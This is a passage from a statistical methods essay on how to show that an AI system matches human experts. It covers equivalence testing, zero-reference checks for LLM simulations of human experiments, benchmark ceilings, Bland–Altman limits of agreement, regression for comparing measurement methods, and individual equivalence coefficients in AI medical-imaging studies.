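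The analysis correctly treats students with the same tutor as related. This leaves 1.59 degrees of freedom, so the data provide about as much information about the size of the error as two or three independent measurements would. The reported interval implies a standard error of about 0.46 points. But judging by the study's comparison with its control group, 140 unrelated sessions would give about 1.2 points, and sharing tutors would normally increase it. With a standard error of 1.2 and all sessions treated as independent, the interval is roughly −2.6 to +1.4, and AI tutoring still passes the equivalence test. With the same standard error and 1.59 degrees of freedom, the interval is roughly −4.8 to +3.7, and it fails. Equivalence to these particular tutors looks well supported, but equivalence to expert tutors in general depends on an error estimate that can't be reliable with only nine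 tutors per section.

Northcutt and colleagues also tested each AI tutor separately, without correcting for the number of tests, and six of 12 passed. The cheapest, Google's Gemma 4 31B, passed with a p-value of 0.044 but would have failed after a correction.

### Could the study have failed anyone?

A study with enough independent observations and a narrow interval can still be unable to tell a good system from a bad one. This lack of assay sensitivity favours a claim of equivalence, as the first section explained. EMA warns in its draft that doubtful assay sensitivity can make an equivalence trial impossible to interpret.

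The most direct check is a third group that receives a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo by about as much as in earlier trials, this trial can detect a drug that does not work. If a placebo group is impossible, EMA expects researchers to plan in advance how they will compare the trial with earlier ones, including the established drug's results, the patients, the departures from the protocol and the amount of missing data. In diseases where assay sensitivity is doubtful from the start, it advises against a non-inferiority trial without a placebo.

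*StudentBench* has such a third group, which watched videos unrelated to the GRE instead of having a tutor. AI tutoring raised scores by 6.15 points more than the videos did (95% interval 4.08 to 8.21). The estimated gap between human tutoring and the videos was nearly 7 points, which is larger than the 4.09-point margin, so the videos would not have passed as equivalent to a human tutor. The study can therefore tell tutoring from no tutoring, but an AI could still pass as equivalent while providing less than half of the human tutors' benefit.

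A standard method of evaluating translations failed this kind of check. Professional translators see a whole translated document and score it passage by passage out of 100, which is supposed to capture how well the document holds together. To test that, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, assembled incoherent documents by taking successive passages from different translation systems. Ten translators made 18,420 judgments without knowing which documents had been assembled this way.

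The coherent documents averaged 86.11 and the incoherent ones 86.93, and the two were equivalent within 3 points by TOST (p < 0.001). Separately, raters compared a coherent and an incoherent version of the same passage, and in 87.3% of trials they chose the coherent one as reading like the work of a single translator. Raters could see the incoherence when asked about it, but the scoring method gave them no way to record it. A developer who used this method to show that an AI's documents are as coherent as a human translator's would probably succeed even if they were not.

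### The zero reference

An equivalence test can also pass a system that has learned nothing if the human result is close to zero. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, November 2026) studies this problem in simulations of social science experiments, in which researchers give a language model the same materials as human participants and measure how much a message changes its answers. They often validate the simulation by showing that the message's effect on the model is equivalent to its effect on people.

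Shao and his co-authors compare the simulation with a *zero reference*, a predictor that always answers "no effect". Let b_H be the effect measured in humans, SE_H its standard error and δ the margin. The zero reference is wrong by exactly the human effect, so it passes the equivalence test when

|b_H| + 1.645 × SE_H < δ

The left-hand side is the zero-reference threshold. It depends only on the human data, so researchers can calculate it before they run a model. Suppose the margin is 0.20 standard deviations (SD) and the human effect is 0.05 SD with a standard error of 0.06 SD. The threshold is about 0.15 SD, which is below the margin, so a prediction of "no effect" passes. A model that passes has then only matched a predictor that ignores the experiment. If the human effect is 0.30 SD instead, the threshold is about 0.40 SD and "no effect" fails, so a pass is more informative.

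The human data also set a lower limit on the margin, which the paper calls the precision floor. If the margin is below 1.645 × SE_H, no independent simulation can pass, however many simulated participants it has. Lowering the floor to 0.10 SD takes about 540 participants in each group of the human experiment. A pass is informative only when the margin lies between the floor and the threshold, a range as wide as the human effect. The paper calls it separation when the simulation passes and the zero reference fails.

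Separation can still happen by luck when the margin is just below the threshold. In one of the paper's examples, the human effect is 0.118 with a standard error of 0.05, so the threshold is almost exactly the 0.20 margin. A simulation that did not respond to the experiment but had a little random noise would separate 43% of the time. The paper therefore gives a formula for the largest margin at which separation is a proper 5% test of whether the simulation responds, which is 0.185 in this example.

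Shao and colleagues applied the check to an archive of 70 US survey experiments for which other researchers had released GPT-4's predictions. The predicted and observed effects had a correlation of 0.81. The archive contains 156 comparisons that the original experimenters had hypotheses about. With a margin of 0.20 SD, GPT-4's prediction was equivalent to the human effect in 58 of them. The zero reference passed 72, including 42 of the 58 that GPT-4 passed. A simulation with no response and the same noise as GPT-4 would be expected to pass about 61.

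GPT-4 passed 16 of the 84 comparisons that the zero reference failed, where a simulation with no response would be expected to pass 1.58. Those 16 passes are the evidence that GPT-4 anticipates how people react. Its total of 58 passes mostly reflects how many of the human effects were small. Shao and his co-authors call this analysis exploratory. They added it after seeing the results of their main study and chose the margin for this archive themselves. They also show why researchers must set the margin before seeing the predictions. If researchers could pick a margin for each comparison afterward, even the simulation with no response would be expected to separate from the zero reference on about 49 of the 156 comparisons.

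Their main study was a preregistered audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, with the tests and margins published beforehand. It reconstructed two experiments in which people read a message about how many others support action on climate change. One had 4,003 participants in the US, and the other had 3,361 in 11 countries. Sonnet answered as each participant, using that person's earlier answers, both with and without the message. The study compared Sonnet with the human participants on the message's average effect on intentions, such as whether people meant to discuss climate change, and on the gradient, which is how much that effect changes with how badly a person had misjudged other people's views. The margin was 0.10 SD.

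| Experiment and quantity | Human result | Sonnet's result | Zero-reference threshold | Does "no effect" pass? | Does Sonnet pass? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, average effect | 0.007 | 0.028 | 0.053 | yes | yes |
| US, gradient | −0.016 | −0.002 | 0.061 | yes | yes |
| 11 countries, average effect | 0.031 | 0.040 | 0.080 | yes | yes |
| 11 countries, gradient | 0.036 | −0.032 | 0.085 | yes | no |

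A zero reference, which assumes no effect, passes all four tests, and Sonnet passes three. The human results were already public when the researchers registered the study, so they could have known then that none of the tests could separate a model from the zero reference. They added the zero-reference check only after seeing the results. Two weaker models, Qwen and Gemma, showed a small negative effect in the US experiment where the human effect was slightly positive, yet both passed the test for that experiment.

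The study also had a control that a simulation showing no effect would fail. People who had underestimated public support the most should raise their estimates the most after reading the true figure. Sonnet's answers followed this pattern in both experiments, with a gradient of −0.162 in the US experiment, compared with −0.182 for people. Sonnet's estimates also changed in the right direction, but by only 0.065 SD on average, about a fifth of the 0.351 SD change among the human participants. The researchers chose this comparison after looking at the data, so it is weaker evidence than the registered tests. It is still the most informative result about Sonnet, because the human effect is large enough that a poor simulation could fail to reproduce it.

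### Benchmarks on which nearly everyone scores high

The same weakness appears in ordinary benchmarks when the questions are too easy. Suppose experts get 97% of 1,000 questions right and an outdated model gets 94%, with only the experts right on 5% of the questions and only the model right on 2%. The 90% interval for the model's score minus the experts' runs from about −4.4 to −1.6 points. The model therefore passes a test for equivalence within 5 points, as would any better model, even though it makes twice as many errors as the experts.

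Now suppose that 850 of the questions are so easy that the experts and the model get all of them right. On the other 150, the experts score 80% and the model scores 60%. Across all 1,000 questions, this 20-point gap shrinks to 3 points. A researcher who wants to know whether an AI matches experts on difficult work should set the margin for difficult questions and test on those. This takes many more difficult questions. If the AI is right and the expert wrong, or the reverse, on 40% of them, showing equivalence within 5 points requires about 1,370. The researcher also has to choose the questions using other people's results, because picking the ones these experts got wrong would unfairly lower the human baseline.

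Shao and colleagues found a ceiling of this kind in a second, exploratory study. In the original experiment, groups of five people pooled information about a decision, and an AI facilitator led them to bring up 2.9 more facts out of 30. When Sonnet played all five members, the groups brought up 27.24 facts without a facilitator. Only 2.76 were left, so the simulation could not have matched the human increase of 2.9. The human data were also imprecise. With 70 groups in each condition, the precision floor was 1.33 facts, nearly half of the effect.

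For a benchmark, the counterpart of the zero reference is a system that nobody would accept as a replacement for the experts, such as an old model or a rule that always gives the most common answer. If the 90% interval for the difference between its average score and the experts' lies inside the margin, the benchmark cannot support a claim of equivalence at that margin. Old models' results are often public, so this check may not require running them again.

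### A control that must fail

A study that collects new data should include a control known to be worse than the human baseline by more than the margin. The control has to go through the same graders, tasks and analysis as the AI, and the researchers should commit in advance to making no claim of equivalence if the control passes the equivalence test.

One way to build a control that should fail the equivalence test is to add errors to the experts' own work. Suppose the margin is 5 points and there are 685 tasks. The researcher takes one expert's answers, replaces correct answers with plausible wrong ones on 10% of the tasks, and gives the result to graders who don't know which version they are grading. If the graders notice every error, the control scores 10 points lower than the original, with a 90% interval from about −11.9 to −8.1, and fails as it should. If they miss 70% of the errors,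 it scores about 3 points lower, with an interval from about −4.1 to −1.9, and passes as equivalent. An AI that made similar errors on an additional 10% of the tasks would also pass.

Because the researcher knows the true size of the damage, the control also measures how much the study underestimates differences. If the graders catch half the errors, a measured gap of 5 points corresponds to a real gap of about 10.

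The control should be worse than the human baseline by only moderately more than the margin, unlike ELIZA, the crude chatbot in Jones and Bergen's Turing test. It should also have the kind of fault that the AI is likely to have, because graders who spot spelling mistakes may still miss an invented fact in a fluent paragraph.

The control must also fail at the margin that the researchers use for their claim. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares several ways of routing text to the specialised parts of a language model. All ten pairs it tests are equivalent at a margin of 0.03 in the model's loss, a measure of prediction error. As a control, the paper uses a different kind of router, which differs from the best of the others by 0.033, with a 90% interval from 0.025 to 0.041. The control fails at 0.03, as intended. The paper also reports that all ten pairs are equivalent at 0.05,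 but the control would pass at that margin too.

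## Limits of agreement and laboratory method comparison

A doctor who uses an AI's tumour measurement to decide one patient's treatment needs to know how far that measurement might be from a radiologist's reading of the same tumour. Comparing averages can't show this. Clinical laboratories have the same problem whenever they replace an instrument, because each result is for a particular patient, so they compare the old and new measurements case by case.

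### Why a high correlation does not show agreement

Researchers who compare two ways of measuring the same thing often report the correlation coefficient, r, which is 1 when the paired results lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, explain that this is a mistake because r is 1 for any rising straight line, but two methods agree only when their results are equal. Simundic (2016), in *Statistical analysis in method comparison studies*, gives an invented example in which one instrument reports five times as much glucose as another in each of ten patients. The correlation is 1.00, although one instrument reads 25 units when the other reads 5.

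The correlation also depends on how much the people being measured differ from one another. Bland and Altman measured how fast 17 colleagues and relatives could breathe out, using a large meter and a small one. The correlation between the two meters was 0.94 for the whole group, but 0.88 for people with readings below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 for the rest. The meters can't agree less well in both subgroups than in the whole group, so the higher correlation only reflects the wider range of readings.

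A wide range of cases can also inflate the correlation in studies of AI. *Automated bone age assessment in a German pediatric cohort* (Gräfe, Beeskow et al., 2023) compared software with three doctors who estimated children's bone age, or skeletal maturity, from hand X-rays. The correlation was 0.98, but the children were 1 to 18 years old, and almost any method can tell a toddler's hand from a teenager's. If the children's bone ages had a standard deviation of only 12 months, errors of the same size would give a correlation of about 0.84.

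### Bland and Altman's limits

Bland and Altman's method uses the differences between the paired results. For each case, the researcher calculates the difference between the two methods and the average of the two, and plots one against the other. The mean of the differences, d, is the bias, and their standard deviation, s, measures how much the disagreement varies from case to case. The limits of agreement are

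d − 1.96 × s and d + 1.96 × s

If the differences between two methods follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean difference. The ends of this range are the limits of agreement. Bland and Altman compared two breathing meters and found a mean difference of only −2.1 litres per minute, but a standard deviation of 38.8. They round 1.96 to 2, which gives limits of about −80 and +76. One person scored 178 on the large meter and 259 on the small one. A doctor could not use the meters interchangeably, even though their averages were nearly the same and their correlation was 0.94.

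The horizontal axis shows the average of the two methods because nobody knows the true value and the average is the best available estimate. Plotting the difference against one method's result would create a false trend, because when the large meter reads too high by chance, its result and its difference from the small meter both increase. Laboratories use a single method on that axis only when they accept it as a reference.

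Researchers then compare the limits with a tolerance, which Bland and Altman recommend setting in advance. For the breathing meters, they suggest that differences of up to 10 litres per minute would not affect treatment, while differences of 100 probably would.

Because the limits are estimates, they need confidence intervals. The standard error of the bias is s/√n, where n is the number of cases, and the standard error of each limit is about √3 times as large. With 17 people, the 95% confidence interval ran from −114 to −45 for the lower limit and from 41 to 110 for the upper limit. A cautious researcher would require the outer ends of these intervals, −114 and 110, to fall within the tolerance, much as an equivalence test requires the whole interval for a difference to be inside the margin. With 100 cases, each interval would extend about a third of s on either side of its limit.

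Bland and Altman also give an example of good agreement between two ways of measuring blood oxygen. The newer one, a clip-on sensor, read lower by 0.42 percentage points on average. The limits of agreement were −2.0 and +2.8 points, which they considered small enough for the sensor to replace the older monitor.

### When the disagreement is uneven

The calculation assumes that the size of the differences doesn't depend on the size of the measurement, and that the differences are roughly normally distributed. *Assessing agreement between methods of measurement*, Altman and Bland's short retrospective on their work, explains that they introduced the plot to check these assumptions and see it as support for the limits, not as the method itself.

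The spread of the differences between two methods often grows with the measurement. For example, an error of 2 millimetres is more likely on a large tumour than on a small one. If the spread grows in proportion to the measurement, the researcher can take logarithms of the data, calculate the limits, and convert them back into ratios. Bland and Altman did this for two ultrasound measurements of how fast the heart muscle shortens, and found that one was usually between 0.80 and 1.27 times the other. They recommend no other transformation, because only logarithms give limits that are easy to interpret.

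When logarithms don't help, a researcher can calculate separate limits for small, medium and large measurements. Ignoring the problem makes the limits too wide for small measurements and too narrow for large ones, as Bland and Altman point out. They suggest that ignoring it is still fairly safe, since the limits will tend to be too wide, but large tumours may be the ones that matter most.

Rare, large errors violate the assumption that differences between methods follow a bell curve. Suppose software measures 99% of tumours with a random error whose standard deviation is 2 millimetres, but outlines the wrong structure in the other 1%, which makes the reading 40 millimetres too large. Compared with exact measurements, its limits of agreement would be about −8 and +9 millimetres. These limits overstate the error, which is usually within 4 millimetres, and don't reveal errors as large as 40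 millimetres. A histogram of the differences would show both groups.

### Human noise sets a floor

The limits of agreement reflect the errors of both methods. Suppose a radiologist's measurements have a random error with a standard deviation of 5 units, and so do the AI's. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the differences is √(5² + 5²), or 7.1, and the limits are about ±13.9. If the AI made no errors, the radiologist's errors alone would still give limits of ±9.8, so a perfect AI would fail if the tolerance were ±8.

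A researcher can lower this floor by comparing the AI with the average of several human readings. If three radiologists make independent errors, the standard deviation of their average is 5/√3, or about 2.9.

| Human measurement | Limits with an error-free AI | Limits with an AI error of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reading | ±9.8 | ±13.9 |
| Average of three readers | ±5.7 | ±11.3 |

Limits calculated against the readers' average, though, show how close the AI comes to that average. A patient usually gets one reader, so replacing that reader with the AI would typically change the measurement by more than these limits suggest. Errors that the AI and the readers share would make all these limits narrower, as a later section explains.

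Wide limits alone don't show whether the AI, the human or both are unreliable, so each method has to measure the same cases at least twice. Bland and Altman's subjects blew twice into each meter. The differences between a person's two readings had a standard deviation of 21.6 litres per minute on the large meter and 28.2 on the small one. Dividing by √2 gives the standard deviation of the error in a single reading, about 15 and 20.

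If these errors were the only source of disagreement, the differences between the meters would have a standard deviation of about 25. The actual standard deviation was 38.8, so more than half of the variance came from something else. Some people consistently scored higher on one meter than on the other. This is the interaction D from the criteria for generic drugs, and averaging more readings per person would not remove it. The estimate is rough because it comes from only 17 people.

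A useful test of an AI system's repeatability needs a new image of the same patient. Most measuring software gives the same answer whenever it gets the same image, so its repeatability looks perfect, but it might give a different answer on a second X-ray taken a few minutes later with the patient in a slightly different position. A second image is easy to get with ultrasound but means extra radiation with X-rays. Human readers should measure the cases again only after they have had time to forget their first answers.

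Once researchers know how much two human readings differ, they can test whether the AI's readings differ from a human's by more than that. The next section covers this comparison, including a validation study of heart ultrasound.

### How a laboratory replaces a measurement procedure

The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) publishes the standard for comparing laboratory procedures, EP09. *Measurement Procedure Comparison and Bias Estimation Using Patient Samples* (2013) explains how to divide patients' samples between two procedures and estimate the bias between them. CLSI reserves the word "bias" for comparisons with a reference procedure that gives true values. Laboratories usually compare a new procedure with the best one available instead, and CLSI calls what they estimate a "difference". Most comparisons between an AI and human readers also estimate a difference in this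 sense.

Simundic describes the design of a typical study. The laboratory first decides how much bias is acceptable, then collects at least 40 patient samples, and preferably 100, that cover the whole range of results doctors act on. A larger study is more likely to include unusual samples, such as those with a substance that interferes with one of the methods. The laboratory measures each sample twice with each method, in random order and preferably within two hours, and spreads the work over at least five days to capture normal variation in the laboratory. It then plots the results and, if there is a gap in the range of values, collects more samples to fill it.

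Laboratories use patient samples partly because manufactured test material may not behave like real blood. CLSI's *Measurement Procedure Comparison in the Clinical Lab* also recommends that the comparison method have less uncertainty than the new one, if necessary by averaging repeated measurements.

### Why ordinary regression misleads

The laboratory next fits a line through the paired results, y = a + b × x, with the old method as x and the new one as y. If a differs from 0, the new method has a constant bias, such as always reading 3 units high. If b differs from 1, it has a proportional bias, which grows with the size of the measurement.

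Ordinary least-squares regression chooses the line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points, as if x had no error. *Linear regression analysis for comparing two measurers or methods of measurement* calls it "rarely acceptable" for comparing methods. Error in x flattens the line. Suppose tumours average 30 millimetres with a standard deviation of 10, a radiologist's error has a standard deviation of 5, and an AI measures every tumour exactly. If the radiologist's readings are x and the AI's are y, the expected slope is the variance of the true sizes divided by the variance of the radiologist's readings, or 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8. When the radiologist reads 50 millimetres, the AI reads 46 on average, because the radiologist's largest readings are the ones most likely to be too high by chance, but the regression makes the AI seem to underestimate large tumours.

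If the AI's error also had a standard deviation of 5, the slope would be 0.8 whichever method was on the horizontal axis. Each method would then appear to underestimate large tumours compared with the other. Therneau (2018), in *Total Least Squares*, points out more generally that the two lines differ and that neither has an expected slope of 1 when the methods agree.

Deming regression allows for error in both methods. It needs λ, the ratio of the variance of the errors in y to the variance of the errors in x. With S_x² and S_y² for the variances of the two sets of results and C for their covariance, the slope is

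b = [S_y² − λS_x² + √((S_y² − λS_x²)² + 4λC²)] / (2C)

In the example with equal errors, both variances are 125, C is 100 and λ is 1, so the slope is 1, the correct value. With the error-free AI, S_y² is 100 and λ is 0, and the slope is also 1. But a researcher who wrongly assumed that this AI was as noisy as the radiologist and set λ to 1 would get a slope of 0.88. The need to estimate λ is another reason to measure every case twice.

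*A machine learning pipeline to classify foetal heart rate deceleration* uses Deming regression to compare software with clinicians, because both are subject to error. The slope was 1.108 (95% interval 1.025 to 1.191). Since the interval excludes 1, the two methods diverge as the values rise, and the paper describes the agreement as unsatisfactory.

*A new biometrical procedure for testing the equality of measurements* (Passing and Bablok, 1983) introduced a method that makes fewer assumptions. It calculates the slope of the line through every pair of points (780 slopes for 40 samples) and takes their median, shifted to correct for steeply negative slopes. A few outliers barely affect the median, the errors need not follow a bell curve, and the conclusion does not depend on which method is plotted on the x-axis.

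Passing–Bablok regression assumes that the relationship is a straight line and, according to *Reliability Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine*, that the errors of both methods have the same distribution. The second assumption suits two similar laboratory instruments better than software and a person. For the error-free AI in the example, the regression would give a slope of about 0.89. A researcher might conclude that the AI has a proportional bias when it only has less random error than the radiologist.

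### Bias where decisions are made

The regression line gives the bias at any value x as a + (b − 1) × x. Laboratories calculate it at the values where doctors make decisions, because positive and negative errors can cancel out in the average bias over the whole range.

*Limitations and opportunities of whole blood bilirubin measurements by GEM premier 4000®* compares two analysers, the GEM and the VITROS, that measure bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice. The mean bias was −0.14 micromoles per litre, practically zero for results between 25 and 361, but the limits of agreement ran from −81.6 to +81.3. The Passing–Bablok line was y = 1.43x − 61.13, so the GEM read too low below about 142 and too high above it. The line predicts a GEM reading of 10 when the VITROS reads 50, and 296 when the VITROS reads 250.

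If doctors treated patients at a reading of 250, a patient who measured about 218 on the VITROS would be over the threshold on the GEM. The GEM would have passed an equivalence test of the averages with almost any margin.

CLSI withdrew the 2013 edition of EP09 in January 2018 because of errors and inconsistencies (Adams, 2018, *CLSI Document EP09 Correction*). These included a definition of bias that was inaccurate when users averaged over the whole range and the regression slope was poor, and an incomplete formula for the confidence interval of the bias at decision points. The corrected edition, published that June, specifies that manufacturers should use regression to describe bias.

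### Allowable total error

EP09 covers bias, and CLSI leaves random error to other standards. But a patient's result contains both, so laboratories often combine them into a total error. A common estimate is

total error = |bias| + 1.65 × SD

where SD is the standard deviation of the new method's own random error. About 95% of results then err by less than this amount in the direction of the bias. The laboratory compares the total with the allowable total error, a limit it has set beforehand for each decision value.

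Suppose the allowable total error in measuring a tumour is 5 millimetres. An AI with a bias of 2 millimetres and a random error of 1.5 has a total error of about 4.5 and passes. An AI with no bias but a random error of 3.5 has a total error of about 5.8 and fails.

Using the new method's own random error avoids the floor set by human noise, because the old method's random error doesn't count against the new one. But a low random error can make up for a large bias, as in the old criteria for generic drugs, so a researcher should also limit the bias separately. Repeated measurements also reveal only errors that change from one repeat to the next, so an AI that misreads the same unusual tumour in the same way every time will seem precise. Laboratories have a similar problem with blood samples that contain an interfering substance, which CLSI covers in a separate standard. The limits of agreement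 include errors of this kind, so an AI study needs both calculations.

The allowable error needs a justification, as an equivalence margin does. *Defining analytical performance specifications* (Sandberg, Fraser and colleagues, 2015) summarises three ways to set it, which laboratory scientists agreed on at a conference in Milan in 2014.

| Basis | What it means | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
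| Clinical outcomes | How measurement errors affect patients' health or treatment, from studies or simulations | Works only where the test, the decision and the outcome are closely linked |
| Biological variation | Keeping measurement noise small compared with natural variation in what is measured | Needs reliable data on that variation, ideally from people in a steady state |
| State of the art | The best performance achievable, or what a given share of laboratories achieves | May have no relation to what patients need |

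Sandberg and colleagues prefer the first two and accept that one measurement may need different limits for different uses. For blood glucose, they suggest simulating the effect on intensive care patients and using outcome studies for people with type 1 diabetes who test themselves.

The biological basis sets the limit from the natural variation of the substance, whereas the scaled margins discussed earlier use the experts' disagreement, so careless laboratories can't loosen the limit by disagreeing with one another. A common rule is that the random error of the measurement should be no more than half of a person's own natural variation, which increases the total variation a doctor sees by about 12%. This basis is less useful for an AI that measures tumours, because a tumour's size hardly changes from one day to the next, and the limit then has to come from the treatment decision. A limit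 based on what most radiologists achieve would be a state-of-the-art limit, with the same weakness that such limits have in the laboratory.

The total error approach is still under debate. Oosterhuis reports in *Analytical performance specifications in clinical chemistry* that the European federation behind the Milan conference set up a group to deal with questions the conference left open, including how to calculate total error.

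Some researchers can use limits published by an outside body. *Stability of arterial blood gas samples after delayed analysis and mechanical stress* shows the German Medical Association's permitted error ranges on its Bland–Altman plots. *Acceptability Limits for Inter-instrument Variability in Viral Serological Tests* found no industry standard for its two instruments, so it derived a 5% threshold from its own data. The paper says this threshold needs validation elsewhere.

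### AI measurements against human readers

In Gräfe and colleagues' study of bone age, the software had a small bias. For the 243 children in its intended age range, its estimates averaged 1.7 months higher than the mean of the three doctors' estimates. The 90% confidence interval for the average difference is roughly 0.9 to 2.5 months, so the software would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 3 months. However, the limits of agreement were wide, at −13.1 and +16.6 months.

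Gräfe and colleagues describe the agreement as excellent but set no tolerance for these limits. The software would fail a tolerance of one year. The estimated limits fall within 18 months, but the confidence interval around the upper limit extends just past that. Because the software was compared with the average of three readers, it would probably differ more from any single doctor. The researchers base their conclusion that it can replace expert readers on another measure, which the next section explains.

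Boissady, De La Comble and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of a Deep Learning Algorithm vs. Humans for Vertebral Heart Scale*, used a numerical criterion. Their software measures heart size on X-rays of cats and dogs, in units of the animal's vertebral length. They compared its measurements with the average of a cardiologist's and a radiologist's on 30 dogs and 30 cats. They accepted the limits of agreement if the standard deviation of the differences was no more than 5% of the average measurement, a figure based on guidance on laboratory imprecision. All eight measurements met the criterion.

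A rule that caps the standard deviation of the differences at 5% of the mean allows limits of agreement of nearly ±10%, because 95% of differences extend to about twice the standard deviation. For dogs, the average heart size was 10.36 vertebrae, and 5% of that is 0.52, but the limits were −0.62 and +0.48. All eight measurements would have failed if the 5% had applied to the limits themselves. It matters more whether a difference of 0.6 vertebrae would change an animal's treatment, and a percentage taken from laboratory guidance doesn't show this. The two specialists also worked in the developer's software, which had already placed its own measuring points. They had to move these points to the centre before starting, but they may have remembered where the points had been.

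Schwarz, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *Can an artificial intelligence powered software reliably assess pelvic radiographs?*, compared software with three surgeons who measured hip angles on X-rays. They based the tolerances for differences between the surgeons on the smallest change that an earlier study could reliably detect. For an angle that shows how well the socket covers the head of the thigh bone, they accepted differences of up to 3° and settled larger ones by consensus.

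They did not apply this tolerance to the software, which measured that angle at 29.1° on average, 3.4° higher than the surgeons' average of 25.7°. Coverage below 21° counts as too little, a sign of an abnormally shallow socket, so a hip that surgeons measure at 19° would, on average, fall in the normal range when measured by the software. Schwarz and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss such cases. The error was also larger in patients with too little coverage, for whom the measurement matters most. The standard error of measurement was 5.2° for their hips, compared with 3.4° for hips with normal coverage, and it reached 7.4° in a group of 11 that also had severe arthritis. An error of 5.2° means that the software and the surgeons could differ by up to about 14° on the same hip.

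These figures also leave out the software's most obvious failures. The software gave no result for 6 of the 300 X-rays, and the researchers excluded another 11 because it had visibly misplaced its measuring points. Excluding those 11 is reasonable if a surgeon will check every output, which took about 16 seconds, compared with almost three minutes to measure by hand. If the software runs unchecked, those images belong in the analysis, and they would widen the limits of agreement.

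## Replacing one human reader of measurements with an AI

Limits of agreement show how far an AI's measurement may fall from a radiologist's, but not whether a second radiologist's would be any closer. If two sonographers typically differ by 10 points when measuring the same heart, and a hospital replaces one of them with software that also differs from the other by 10 points, its measurements become no less consistent. Researchers can test for this without knowing the right answer by comparing how much the AI disagrees with the experts to how much the experts disagree with one another.

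### Disagreement measured against disagreement

The method comes from radiology, where there is often no reference standard for checking a new kind of scan. Omoumi and Obuchowski (2021), in *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard*, give the example of scans for back pain, where surgery is rare and reveals only part of what a scan shows. They warn against treating the old scan as the correct answer, because a new method often repeats the old one's errors and so looks far more accurate than it is. They recommend measuring how well readers agree when they all use the old method, and then how well they agree when one of them uses the new one.

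*Testing for interchangeability of imaging tests* (Obuchowski, Subhas and Schoenhagen, 2014) shows why agreement alone is not enough to justify replacing one measurement method with another. A semi-automatic measurement of the aortic valve matched the manual one in 87.6% of cases. But replacing one of two experts' manual measurements with it would increase the frequency of disagreement by 1.7% to 12.2%.

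For numerical results, they use the individual equivalence index:

γ = Q_TR − Q_RR

T is the new ("test") method and R is the existing ("reference") one. Q_TR is the average squared difference between a T measurement and an R measurement of the same patient, and Q_RR is the average squared difference between two R measurements of the same patient. An index of zero means that switching from R to T adds no disagreement.

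Zanchi, Richard and colleagues (2020), in *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy*, used a version of the test for yes-or-no findings and categories. Three radiologists read 50 spine scans with a standard and a shorter set of images. The researchers accepted a loss in agreement of less than 5 percentage points, which they call a non-inferiority test. The upper end of the 95% interval for the loss never exceeded 1.4 points, so the shorter set passed. It passed even for Schmorl's nodes (small dents in the vertebrae), on which the radiologists agreed little better than chance with either set. A new method can therefore pass by matching an old one that is unreliable.

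In that study the same people used both methods. When an AI replaces a person, the "existing method" is a group of different people, and Q_RR compares one person's readings with another's. In *Assessing Individual Agreement*, Barnhart, Kosinski and Haber evaluated a digital blood pressure device by treating three observers as if one observer had measured three times. They justified this with earlier data in which two trained observers differed no more from each other than one observer's repeated readings did. Readers of medical images often have individual habits, such as tending to measure large. Q_RR then includes the differences these habits cause, so the AI is allowed to differ more from the readers.

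### From the index to the coefficient

The index is in squared units, which are hard to interpret. Barnhart and colleagues divide it by half of Q_RR to get the individual equivalence coefficient:

IEC = (Q_TR − Q_RR) / (Q_RR / 2)

This is the FDA's old criterion for individual bioequivalence, applied to any measurement. Suppose each reader's error has a variance of σ_R², the AI's has a variance of σ_T², the AI's bias is m, and all the errors are independent. Two readers then differ by 2σ_R² on average, in squared units, and the AI differs from a reader by m² + σ_T² + σ_R². Substituting these into the formula gives

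IEC = (m² + σ_T² − σ_R²) / σ_R²

An unbiased AI with the same error variance as a reader gets 0. An AI that makes no errors gets −1, because it still differs from each reader by that reader's error. The table shows what other values mean. The "typical difference" is the square root of the average squared difference.

| IEC | Average squared AI–human difference, compared with human–human | Typical difference | AI's error variance, if unbiased and independent |
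| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 50% lower | 29% lower | zero |
| −0.25 | 12.5% lower | 6% lower | 25% lower |
| 0 | the same | the same | the same |
| 0.25 | 12.5% higher | 6% higher | 25% higher |
| 2.4948 (the old drug limit) | 125% higher | 50% higher | 3.5 times as high |

Unlike a correlation, the IEC does not improve when the patients differ more from one another. Barnhart and colleagues reanalysed measurements of knee angles in 29 people, taken with a manual and an electronic device. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in readings that comes from real differences between people, was 0.96, which suggests excellent agreement. The IEC was about 6, well above the limit used for drugs. The two devices typically differed by only about 2.4°, but the IEC was large because repeated manual readings differed by even less, about 1.2°. Barnhart and colleagues suggest dividing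 by a fixed value when the existing method is this precise.

Another solution is to set the margin in the measurement's own units. *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index* (2026), which compares two X-ray views of children's hips, set a margin of 3° in advance for the square root of the index. If readers of the standard view typically differ by 4°, this margin allows a typical difference of 5° when one of them uses the other view, since √(4² + 3²) = 5. Unlike a margin on the coefficient, the 3° margin does not widen when readers are careless.

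Gräfe and colleagues set no margin for their bone-age software and counted it as interchangeable with the doctors if the index was zero or less. The index was −14.3 squared months, with a 95% interval from −27.6 to −1.1. Their other results imply that the software typically differed from a doctor by about 9.9 months and that two doctors differed by about 10.6. For boys alone the index was −6.9, with an interval from −26.0 to +12.7, so the data do not show that the software agreed better with the doctors than the doctors did with each other. Gräfe and colleagues still called it interchangeable for both sexes. The claim for boys would have been easier to defend if they had adopted a margin beforehand, such as the IEC limit of 0.25 used in an earlier heart study. An index of 12.7 corresponds to an IEC of about 0.22, which would have met that limit. The software's estimates were also biased for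 boys, averaging 3.4 months too high, while for girls they were almost exactly right on average.

### The echocardiography validation

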